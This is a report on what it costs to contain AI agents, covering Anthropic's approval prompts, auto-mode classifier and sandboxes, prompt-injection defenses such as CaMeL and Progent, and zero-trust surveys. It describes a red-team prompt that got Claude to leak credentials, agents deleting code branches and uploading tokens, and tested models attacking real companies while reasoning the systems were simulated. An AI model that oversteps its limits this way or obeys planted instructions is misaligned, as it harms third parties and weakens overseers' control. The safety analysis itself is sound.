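Netflix could trim a program's permissions because the program did much the same work every month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells agents that may get a different task every time and uses many of them itself. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic's engineers published in May 2026, explains how they limit three products and where the limits failed. Willison (2026), a software developer, praised the account because sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

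By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, something it would have refused to do a year earlier. Its developers were getting more done. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but each failure could now do more damage. Anthropic's engineers compare two ways to limit that damage: having a person approve the agent's actions, and restricting what the agent can access.

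### Asking a person first

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs on the user's computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. If a programmer asked it to fix a rounding error in payroll software, it could find the faulty line without asking, but would then need the programmer's approval four times: to edit the file, run the tests, download a missing library and run the tests again.

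Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic says that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, and that this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks of the launch. Its developer documentation adds that the constant interruptions slow the work down.

People approved 93% of the requests, so about 13 of every 14 interruptions ended with the agent doing what it would have done anyway. The reviewers may still have been careful, since most of the requests were presumably harmless and deserved approval. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how many harmful actions people approved and whether that number rose as the requests piled up, but Anthropic publishes neither figure.

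If 100 programmers each get 50 requests a day and spend 15 seconds on each (these numbers are invented), the interruptions take about 4,800 hours a year, or 2.6 engineer-years.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This depends on noticing problems, which gets harder as the agent's commands grow more complicated or when one person runs several agents at once.

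### Letting a model approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a way to automate most approvals. It also reported that the company keeps a log of incidents in which its agents did more than their users wanted. One agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, with no attacker involved.

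In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit the project it is working on without any check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If that decision is to block, it considers the action again at greater length. It sees what the user wrote and what the agent proposes to do, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor text an attacker has planted in a document can persuade it to approve an action.

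When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

Anthropic measured both stages on its employees' real work and on artificial attempts to send data out:

| | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
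| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look cuts needless blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which got past the classifier, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If a company's agents attempted one overeager action a week, about nine a year would get through at the measured rate.

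In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The agent in OpenAI's example of the lapsed subscription made the same mistake.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. It is a large improvement for the users who had switched off all requests. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be a step backward for someone who reads every request carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

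### Limiting what the agent can reach

The second approach, containment, uses sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems) and controls on outgoing traffic. These limits apply regardless of why the agent does something. If the company's passwords are never inside the agent's environment, the agent can't send them out, whether a careless user, an attacker or its own overeagerness leads it to try.

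Anthropic's engineers learned how much this matters from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send login credentials outside the company. In 25 attempts with that prompt, Claude sent them 24 times. The model's own defenses look for departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. The engineers concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped it. (When staff discussed the prompt in the company's chat, somebody pointed out that some internal agents read the chat.)

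Claude does much better against instructions hidden in material it reads. On one benchmark of such attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 fell for about 0.1% of single attempts. The rate rose to 5% or 6% when an attacker could adapt and try 100 times. A payroll agent that reads mail from the public lets attackers try as often as they like, so the higher rate is the one to plan for.

### Why three products needed three designs

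The chat website claude.ai runs code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers whose files disappear after each session. Nobody has to approve the agent's actions, because there is little it can damage. The isolation also makes the agent less useful, since it can't open files on the user's computer or keep a workspace from one day to the next. Most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and making internal services identify themselves to each other.

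A programming agent would be of little use without the programmer's files, so Anthropic couldn't isolate Claude Code in the same way. But it could expect most users to understand the commands they were approving, so it kept the approval requests. It also added a sandbox in which the agent can change files in the project's folder but can't use the network unless someone allows it. Requests fell by 84%, which would cut the time lost in the example of the 100 programmers from 2.6 engineer-years to about 0.4. However, someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that requires the network weakens the isolation.

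Claude Cowork is for general office work, and its users can't be expected to judge a programmer's command. A payroll clerk who sees one will either approve it blindly or give up. Anthropic therefore wanted a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgment. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Each folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

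Strong isolation also caused problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that plans the work and talks to the user outside the virtual machine, but kept running code inside it. It also moved out some of the software that connects Cowork to other programs, which had been hard to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated.

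Customers' security teams then asked why their intrusion-detection software couldn't see what Cowork was doing. The barrier that confined the agent also blocked that software. Anthropic offers logs that administrators can retrieve afterward, but concedes that these aren't equivalent to live monitoring. The Justice Department has detection software on 275,000 endpoints, and that software would be unable to see Cowork's activity on any endpoint that ran it.

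A company estimating the burden of limiting its own agents can't apply the figure for one of these designs to the others. A virtual machine takes time to start and reduces visibility, while a sandbox with requests takes up users' attention. A firm with a programming agent, a payroll agent and a customer chatbot would probably have to work out the right limits for each separately, although it could reuse some components.

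Anthropic's failures also suggest that review time should go to custom-built components. The parts Anthropic built itself failed, while the standard components, which outsiders had been attacking for years, held up. In one case, an outside researcher reported that a malicious file could get Cowork to send a user's documents to a stranger through a destination that the traffic filter had to allow. The engineers had thought of the filter as a list of safe addresses. They now treat each entry as permission for anything anyone can do at that address, and they added a check on whose session the traffic belongs to. Google's access proxy was similarly broad.

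### An internet cutoff that nobody had checked

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computer systems. In one kind of exercise, the model has to find secret information on a machine belonging to a fictional company. Anthropic switches off the safeguards that normally block hacking to find out what the model can do. Safety then depends on keeping the test environment isolated.

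In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such an environment before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and within two days found three in which Claude had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three happened in environments built by Irregular, a security firm that prepares tests for AI companies. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

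In the incident with the most serious effects, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

Anthropic, which publishes a zero-trust framework for its customers, had in effect trusted that the test environment was cut off from the internet because it was supposed to be. The prompt described a limit that the network didn't enforce. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the tests live would each have helped expose the problem sooner. The check need not be expensive, since a short program could try to open an outside web page from each machine and cancel the test if it succeeded.

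The National Guard Bureau had made a comparable assumption about the Army and the Air Force, but it came to light when a plan was due. Anthropic had no such deadline, and an open connection causes no errors. It also draws no complaints, whereas Google's help desk knew that people complain when restrictions block too much.

The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these, and the company found no further cases of similar severity.

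(The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 in August. There the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, and it took actions they hadn't authorized.)

Google had a similar case. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May during a test run by Irregular, which had apparently configured it wrongly. The models reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the incident only in September. By then it was one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Meta's lapse had become public a month earlier, in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

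Irregular was involved in both the Google and the Anthropic cases, so the two cases aren't independent evidence of how often AI companies leave their limits unchecked. They do suggest that companies should test a supplier's isolation themselves, because several customers may rely on the same setup.

### Anthropic's revised judgment of its models

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, which is a fault in the model's own conduct. By the end of August, it had concluded that the models' conduct was also at fault. It blames recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way lets the model continue).

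The July judgment had relied on what the models wrote while they worked. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The investigators later edited the evidence the model saw and reran the model from various points in the transcript. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

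The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An unreleased research model stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. That may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

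The investigation supports Nadella's warning that companies shouldn't depend on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tried several monitors on the transcripts of the three original incidents. One that read the models' reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's behavior, because after reading that reasoning the monitor too concluded that everything was simulated. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents. A new monitor that can stop a test while it is running reliably caught the behavior, but Anthropic built it after learning of the incidents, which makes this a weaker test.

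Newer models do better but are still not safe to leave unguarded. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. A payroll department can isolate its machines without knowing what was wrong with the models.

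### What the company changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company's hacking tests had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused the tests and restarted them with more layers. A new monitor blocks a suspicious action, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation.

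Under new rules, outside testers who use unreleased models without the usual safeguards should run them in environments with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model itself look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the evaluation begins. Prompts must state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment that may turn out to be false.

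Testers should also make sure that each exercise has a solution, because an agent that can't complete its task by the intended route often looks for another one. In an office, a payroll agent that has lost access to the timesheets may look for the hours somewhere else. Companies that tighten an agent's permissions should therefore check that it can still do its job, for safety as well as productivity.

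Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and part of it was still on hold at the end of August. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI also reported slowing some training. Google and Meta don't seem to have published comparable accounts of what they changed.

### METR's view

In October, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's safeguards by reviewing part of a risk report the company had issued in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of the filters meant to keep Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

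In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They give less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

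METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and calls its review relatively lightweight, so like GAO's audit of the civilian agencies, the review mainly assesses a document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions didn't change. Later reviews should go deeper, because Anthropic signed an agreement in September that lets METR investigate the test incidents with access to transcripts and staff. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that access widened further in October.

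If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, even if the safeguards don't get worse. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. It is much easier to test whether a sandbox can reach the internet, and a company can repeat that test with every new model.

### 150 engineers for part of a year

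Anthropic began a large security effort months before it discovered the incidents. In early April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because employees were running so many agents. Much of the work that followed resembled what Google had done. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to sensitive systems, made internal services verify each other's identity, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and retired old shared services.

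About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the engineers stayed. If they stayed eight to 13 weeks on average, their work comes to roughly 26 to 42 engineer-years. That would overstate the work spent on access limits alone, because some of the engineers worked on reliability and privacy. The estimate also doesn't cover the whole effort, since it leaves out the researchers, the security team and the features that customers got later than planned.

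Despite that work, Anthropic overlooked the tests, especially those that outside firms ran. It had been monitoring some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

These accounts contain only one staffing figure, the 150 engineers, and no sums of money. Anthropic doesn't report how many people built or maintain the three products' limits. It says that the second stage of auto mode's classifier costs more to run than the first, but not how much either adds to a customer's bill. It also doesn't give the cost of the paused tests and training, or of having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts to find out what an unchecked connection had let through.

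## CaMeL: what restrictions cost an agent in finished tasks

The budgets described so far cover software, staff and contractors, but not the work a restricted agent can no longer do. Researchers can measure this loss by giving an agent the same tasks with and without restrictions and counting how many it finishes in each case. Several groups have done this with CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

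In two reruns from 2026, agents finished between nearly half and two-thirds fewer tasks with CaMeL's rules switched on. Newer designs have recovered much of that loss, partly by having people help.

### Sending Dana the overtime report

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an agent to send Dana the overtime report she requested at the last meeting, and adds that Dana's address is in the meeting notes. An ordinary agent reads the notes itself, so an instruction planted in them could get it to email the salary table as well.

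CaMeL divides the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the list of tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, gets Dana's address and the report's title from them, fetches the report and emails it.

A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes. It can't call tools and returns only the address and the title. The planning model doesn't see these either, because its program refers to them by placeholders. The planted line therefore can't add another email to the program.

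It could still give a stranger's address as Dana's. To guard against this, an interpreter, which runs the program line by line, records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Anything derived from that data inherits the record. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its input data and the origin of that data against a policy.

Suppose the policy allows an email if the clerk typed the address or if the recipient already has access to the attachment. The stranger meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email. If Dana works in payroll and has access to the report, the email to her goes out. But if she is an outside auditor without access, the interpreter blocks it, because her address and the stranger's look the same in its records. The clerk can get around this by looking up the address and typing it in, which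 is part of the job the agent was supposed to do.

The tracking also has gaps, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe in *The LLMbda Calculus*. For example, a program could set a marker and clear it only if an account balance was low. If the balance was high, the program would skip the clearing step, and the interpreter would never label the marker as secret. A later step could then reveal that the balance was high by sending an email if the marker was still set.

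### Tasks lost to rules, plans and broken programs

The auditor's email fails because of a rule, which the company could rewrite. Other tasks fail because the planning model has to write its program before the agent has read anything. In the monthly payroll check, for example, the model might leave out a step for searching the clerk's mailbox. It can add branches for different results, but only for those it predicts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method to agents that operate a screen, and the model still writes the plan, including loops and branches, in advance. Finally, the model may write a program that doesn't run, which is the model's own error.

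Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Two groups ran CaMeL on parts of it with the policy checks on and off. CaMeL's two models and program remain when the checks are off, so the difference shows the effect of the checks alone. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, used the 21 Slack tasks. Garby and colleagues used the 16 banking tasks and ran each three times.

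| Tasks and model | Finished, rules off | Finished, rules on |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Slack, GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With so few tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the loss is large in every row. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES, a related design, found smaller losses, of up to 30%. The reruns may look worse partly because they cover only two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

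Some of these losses are hard to call defects. Garby and colleagues quote the team behind the Slack test as saying that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Several of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which a rule against acting on untrusted text forbids.

Broken programs are mainly a problem for weaker models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most small enough to run on a single computer. On eight of them, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, even after up to ten repair attempts. The worst model had a failure rate of 68%. Within one family of models, the rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest to 3.3% for the largest.

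Strong models rarely have this trouble. Zhou and colleagues built another system, ELBA, in which the four models from the Slack test had to write programs in Haskell, a demanding language. The models failed to produce an acceptable program in only 7 of 2,688 runs. So for a company that uses a leading model, the remaining loss comes mostly from the rules and from planning ahead. Neither rerun included an agent with no defense, so they don't show how many tasks are lost to planning ahead alone.

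### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide what kind of data each tool may receive. CaMeL's developers did this before the tests by writing a policy for each of the four groups of tasks in AgentDojo, which has 74 tools in all. A company would have to write policies for its own tools. Its payroll manager, for example, would have to decide whether an outside auditor may receive an overtime report. AgentDojo's scores count finished tasks and successful attacks, so they don't include the hours spent on these decisions.

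The rules also depend on labels, which AgentDojo doesn't provide. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, therefore added its own, marking a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A company has no list of what attackers will target, so it would probably have to mark much more of its data as untrusted, and the rules would then restrict more of its agents' work.

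Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, derives crude rules from the tools' descriptions, so nobody has to write policies by hand. It treats a tool whose name begins with "get" or "list" as read-only, and one whose name begins with "send" or "pay" as making a change. CapLite allows a change only if the user specified in the request whom or what it will affect. It would stop at Dana's address, which appears only in the notes, and ask the clerk to confirm it.

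### Progent: a list of permitted actions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler limit that leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages, but only to Alice. If no rule covers a call, Progent blocks it and tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way. Progent doesn't track where data came from.

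People can write rules that always apply, such as a ban on a sensitive tool. For everything else, a model writes rules to fit the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Since an attacker might trick that model, a separate program uses formal logic to compare the new rules with the old ones. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, and any that add permissions need approval. In Dana's case, the first rules might let the agent only open the notes. Once the agent has read them, the model would propose allowing an email to the address they contain, and someone would have to approve the change.

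On AgentDojo, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. Only 6% of the revisions needed approval, and the main test approved all of these automatically to imitate a careless user. This made the test demanding for security but made tasks easier to finish, because nobody refused a request or was slow to answer it.

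Others have found larger losses. Xu and colleagues had each of their 15 models write its own Progent rules, and compared the results with CaMeL, CapLite and an agent without restrictions:

| | Tasks finished when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
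| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

Progent's rules were too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. During attacks, they blocked 25% to 77% of the changes agents tried to make, depending on the model, but still let 676 attacks through. Writing the rules by hand wouldn't necessarily fix this, since *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes in them too. In *INFUSE* (2026), an adapted version of Progent reduced finished tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models and didn't measurably reduce attacks, but the paper limits this result to its own adaptation.

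### Extra computation

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually pay by the token. CaMeL used 3.3 times as many tokens as the unrestricted agent. It also finished fewer tasks, so it used about six times as many tokens per completed task. These figures include runs under attack, which made up most of the total. Repairing broken programs used some of the extra tokens, so a stronger model would probably need fewer of them.

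The delay can be more noticeable than the bill. *AttriGuard* (2026), which tested older models under attack, found that CaMeL took 10 to 100 times as long as an agent without defenses. Judging by the paper's other timings, the undefended agent needed about 12 seconds per task, so CaMeL would have taken 2 to 20 minutes. This hardly matters for an overnight payroll check, but a clerk waiting for one email would give up.

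Restrictions don't always add computation. CapLite used fewer tokens than the unrestricted agent, but it finished less than half as many tasks.

### Whether the loss has shrunk

Better models haven't much reduced the number of tasks agents fail because of CaMeL's rules. In the Slack test, the rules still kept all four models from finishing most of their tasks, though newer models have since overtaken those four. Better designs have helped more than better models have.

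ELBA, built by Zhou and colleagues, lets an agent read something and then decide what to do next. When the agent reads untrusted data, its permissions drop to match how far the data's source is trusted. With these rules on, ELBA finished eight to ten of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL but about 40% fewer than it finished with the rules off. It also took three times as long as CaMeL.

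In the same experiment, all four models resisted every one of the benchmark's standard attacks even without the rules, so in those tests the rules reduced the number of tasks finished without preventing any attacks. The researchers then simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read a planted instruction had to obey it. Up to 42% of those attacks succeeded without the rules, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. Anthropic's finding that persistent attackers sometimes get through is a reason to take the worst case seriously.

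Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planning model approve untrusted data that the task depends on. The model must do this before it reads any data, so an attacker can't influence that decision. With GPT-5.2, Randori finished 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share and about as many as CaMeL finished without rules. Without these approvals, Randori's results fell by 10 to 12 percentage points on the two other models tested.

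Vouching carries a risk, though a small one here. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both in a task where the user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A record of where the text came from doesn't show whether the bill in the file is real or forged.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss in performance. Its agents write code in a language that tracks which files and services each piece of code can use and rejects unsafe programs before they run. But each agent needs a set of tools tailored to its work, so avoiding some of the lost tasks takes more engineering.

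Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a restricted agent that may never ask for help against an unrestricted one that may do anything without asking. Many real agents need a person's approval before they change anything. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent with this requirement finished only 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without needing any approval. FIDES, which needs approval only for actions that its rules can't clear, finished 50.1%. Prudentia, the team's own version, finished 59.1%. It tells the agent the rules so that the agent can plan with them in mind.

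When approvals were allowed, Prudentia finished 73.2% of the tasks with a slightly newer model, o4-mini. It needed about 19 approvals in total, or roughly one for every four finished tasks. FIDES finished 75.7% but needed about 37. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten things to do, the clerk can approve the email once and let the agent work through the list, which also reduces approval fatigue.

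The argument holds for a company whose agents already have to ask for approval, because restricting them could reduce interruptions. A company that lets its agents act freely has no approvals to eliminate, so it would notice only the blocked tasks and the new requests.

### How closely the benchmark resembles office work

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and names the file it is in. The agent can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it starts. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. The average task takes about 3.5 steps.

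Li and colleagues wrote 60 harder tasks, averaging seven steps across three applications. Each requires the agent to replan and follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a message on a checkout page to log in first. With no defense, three of the four main models finished 52% to 60% of these tasks, and Llama 3.3 finished 10%. With CaMeL, none of the four finished any. With Progent, GPT-4o fell from 53% to 7%, and the best result was 25%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses to the larger number of tools, which made accurate rules harder to write. Errors then accumulated until the rules blocked almost everything useful.

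All four models are now old. A newer one might write better Progent rules, but under CaMeL it would still struggle to plan for pages it hasn't seen. The test was also harsh because it told agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which they could have done in an office.

Most office work probably falls between the two benchmarks. The monthly payroll check resembles AgentDojo. Investigating why overtime has gone up is closer to the harder set, and CaMeL's results there suggest that a fixed plan would be nearly useless for it. To learn what it would lose, a company should test its own tasks and count the two kinds separately.

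Benchmarks also treat the rules as fixed. If a policy blocks the auditor's email in January, the payroll manager can add an exception, and the same email will go out in February. Losses on repeated work should therefore shrink over the first few months, although each exception takes someone's time and may widen the agent's access.

The scoring is also all or nothing. If the task required every record to be right, a payroll agent that checked 500 employees, corrected the simple errors and left one mismatch for the clerk would fail. In a budget, that failure would amount to only the minutes the clerk spends finding the email about the four-day week.

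## Where organizations cut corners

In the CaMeL example, a payroll manager could get an auditor's email through by adding an exception. That takes a minute and lets the report go out, but the agent keeps slightly more access than before. Someone may revoke that access within a few months, or it may remain for years. Organizations make the same kind of choice when they skip part of an inventory, let several programs share a password, or put off a difficult system until next year.

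### Five shortcuts in five organizations

The table marks the shortcuts documented in public accounts. A blank cell means the shortcut doesn't appear in those accounts, but the organization may still have taken it.

| | No complete inventory | Exceptions without an end date | Broad or shared credentials | Hard systems left for later | Plans or tool purchases counted as progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
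| Google | Lost track of who still used the old network | Openings in the restricted network lasted much longer than expected | | The last 20% of the migration | |
| Civilian agencies | At least four plans didn't fully identify people and programs | | | | Some 2024 goals required only a plan |
| Defense Department | One component couldn't list its equipment | | | Weapons and building controls | The 14% figure came from components' plans |
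| Netflix | | | New software got more permissions than it needed | | |
| Anthropic | Didn't know that some test machines were online | | Standing access to sensitive systems, cut back in 2026 | | |

The inventory column has the most entries. An incomplete inventory doesn't delay a project, because a company can buy a gateway and protect the systems it knows about while the others run as before. But government auditors also looked specifically for incomplete inventories, which partly explains the number of entries.

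Google is the only one of the five organizations with an entry for exceptions, and that entry may not apply to exceptions that service owners were accountable for, which had enforced end dates. Google is also the only one that moved most of its staff and then described what was left, while an agency still writing its plan has few exceptions to lose track of.

Netflix deliberately gave new software more permissions than it needed and had a program ready to remove the extra ones. This shortcut is much less worrying than granting wildcard permissions that nobody plans to revisit.

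The table has no column for the mistake that harmed Anthropic most, relying on a limit that nobody had tested. The five rows also aren't a fair sample of organizations, because Google, Netflix and Anthropic chose to publish their accounts, and companies that did worse had less reason to publish theirs.

### Companies at large

In late 2023, Gartner (2024), a firm that sells research and advice to corporate technology departments, surveyed 303 security leaders. It found that for most organizations, a zero-trust strategy covers half or less of their systems and reduces their overall risk by a quarter or less. Only 16% said their strategy would cover 75% or more of their systems, and 11% expected it to cover less than 10%.

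These answers describe the scope respondents intended to cover. The share they had already brought under control was presumably smaller.

Gartner reported that 63% of organizations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. But all 303 respondents came from organizations that had implemented one or planned to. If the 63% is a share of those respondents, the share among all organizations was lower. "Partly" could also include organizations that had done very little. Gartner benefits when companies consider zero trust both normal and hard, because they then need advice. However, an interest in promoting zero trust wouldn't lead it to understate coverage.

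GAO has no product to sell, and its audit is much newer. But the audit covers only civilian agencies and their plans, and most of those plans didn't fully follow the guidance.

Federal employees had expected faster progress. Security Magazine describes a survey of 300 of them in which 63% said their agencies would meet the 2024 goals on time or early. About three-quarters said their agency had a formal strategy, but only 52% said it was actively implementing one. Half had trouble identifying the technologies they needed, and 58% named rebuilding or replacing old systems as a main challenge. WashingtonExec (2022) quotes a director at GDIT, the government contractor behind the survey. GDIT sells technology services to agencies, so it had a reason to emphasize the obstacles, but the optimism about the deadline came from the employees.

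### How much access companies give their AI

Surveys about AI agents are newer, and companies that sell security products pay for many of them. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) is the source of the claim that 70% of organizations give AI more access than they would give a person. Teleport, which sells identity and access management software, including for AI agents, commissioned a research firm to interview 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025. All of them worked at organizations with at least 500 employees, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* adds that they were in the United States.

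The interviewers asked how the AI systems' privileges compared with what a human doing the same task would receive. Of the respondents, 51% said the AI had slightly more access and 19% said significantly more, so most of the 70% answered "slightly". The figure also covers more than agents, because Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure includes chat tools that search company knowledge and software that detects incidents.

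An AI agent can have more access than a person without having too much. A payroll agent that checks every record overnight, for example, needs to read more records than a clerk who handles one department. Yet Teleport calls the group with more access "over-privileged" when it compares incident rates. It found that 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI had or suspected an incident involving AI, compared with 17% of those that limited the AI to what its task required.

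Teleport (2026) announced that companies with excessive permissions were experiencing 4.5 times more security incidents, but its survey compared the share of organizations that reported any incident, not the number of incidents. If the group without excessive permissions was the remaining 30% of the sample, it had about 60 organizations, about ten of which reported an incident. Chance is still unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

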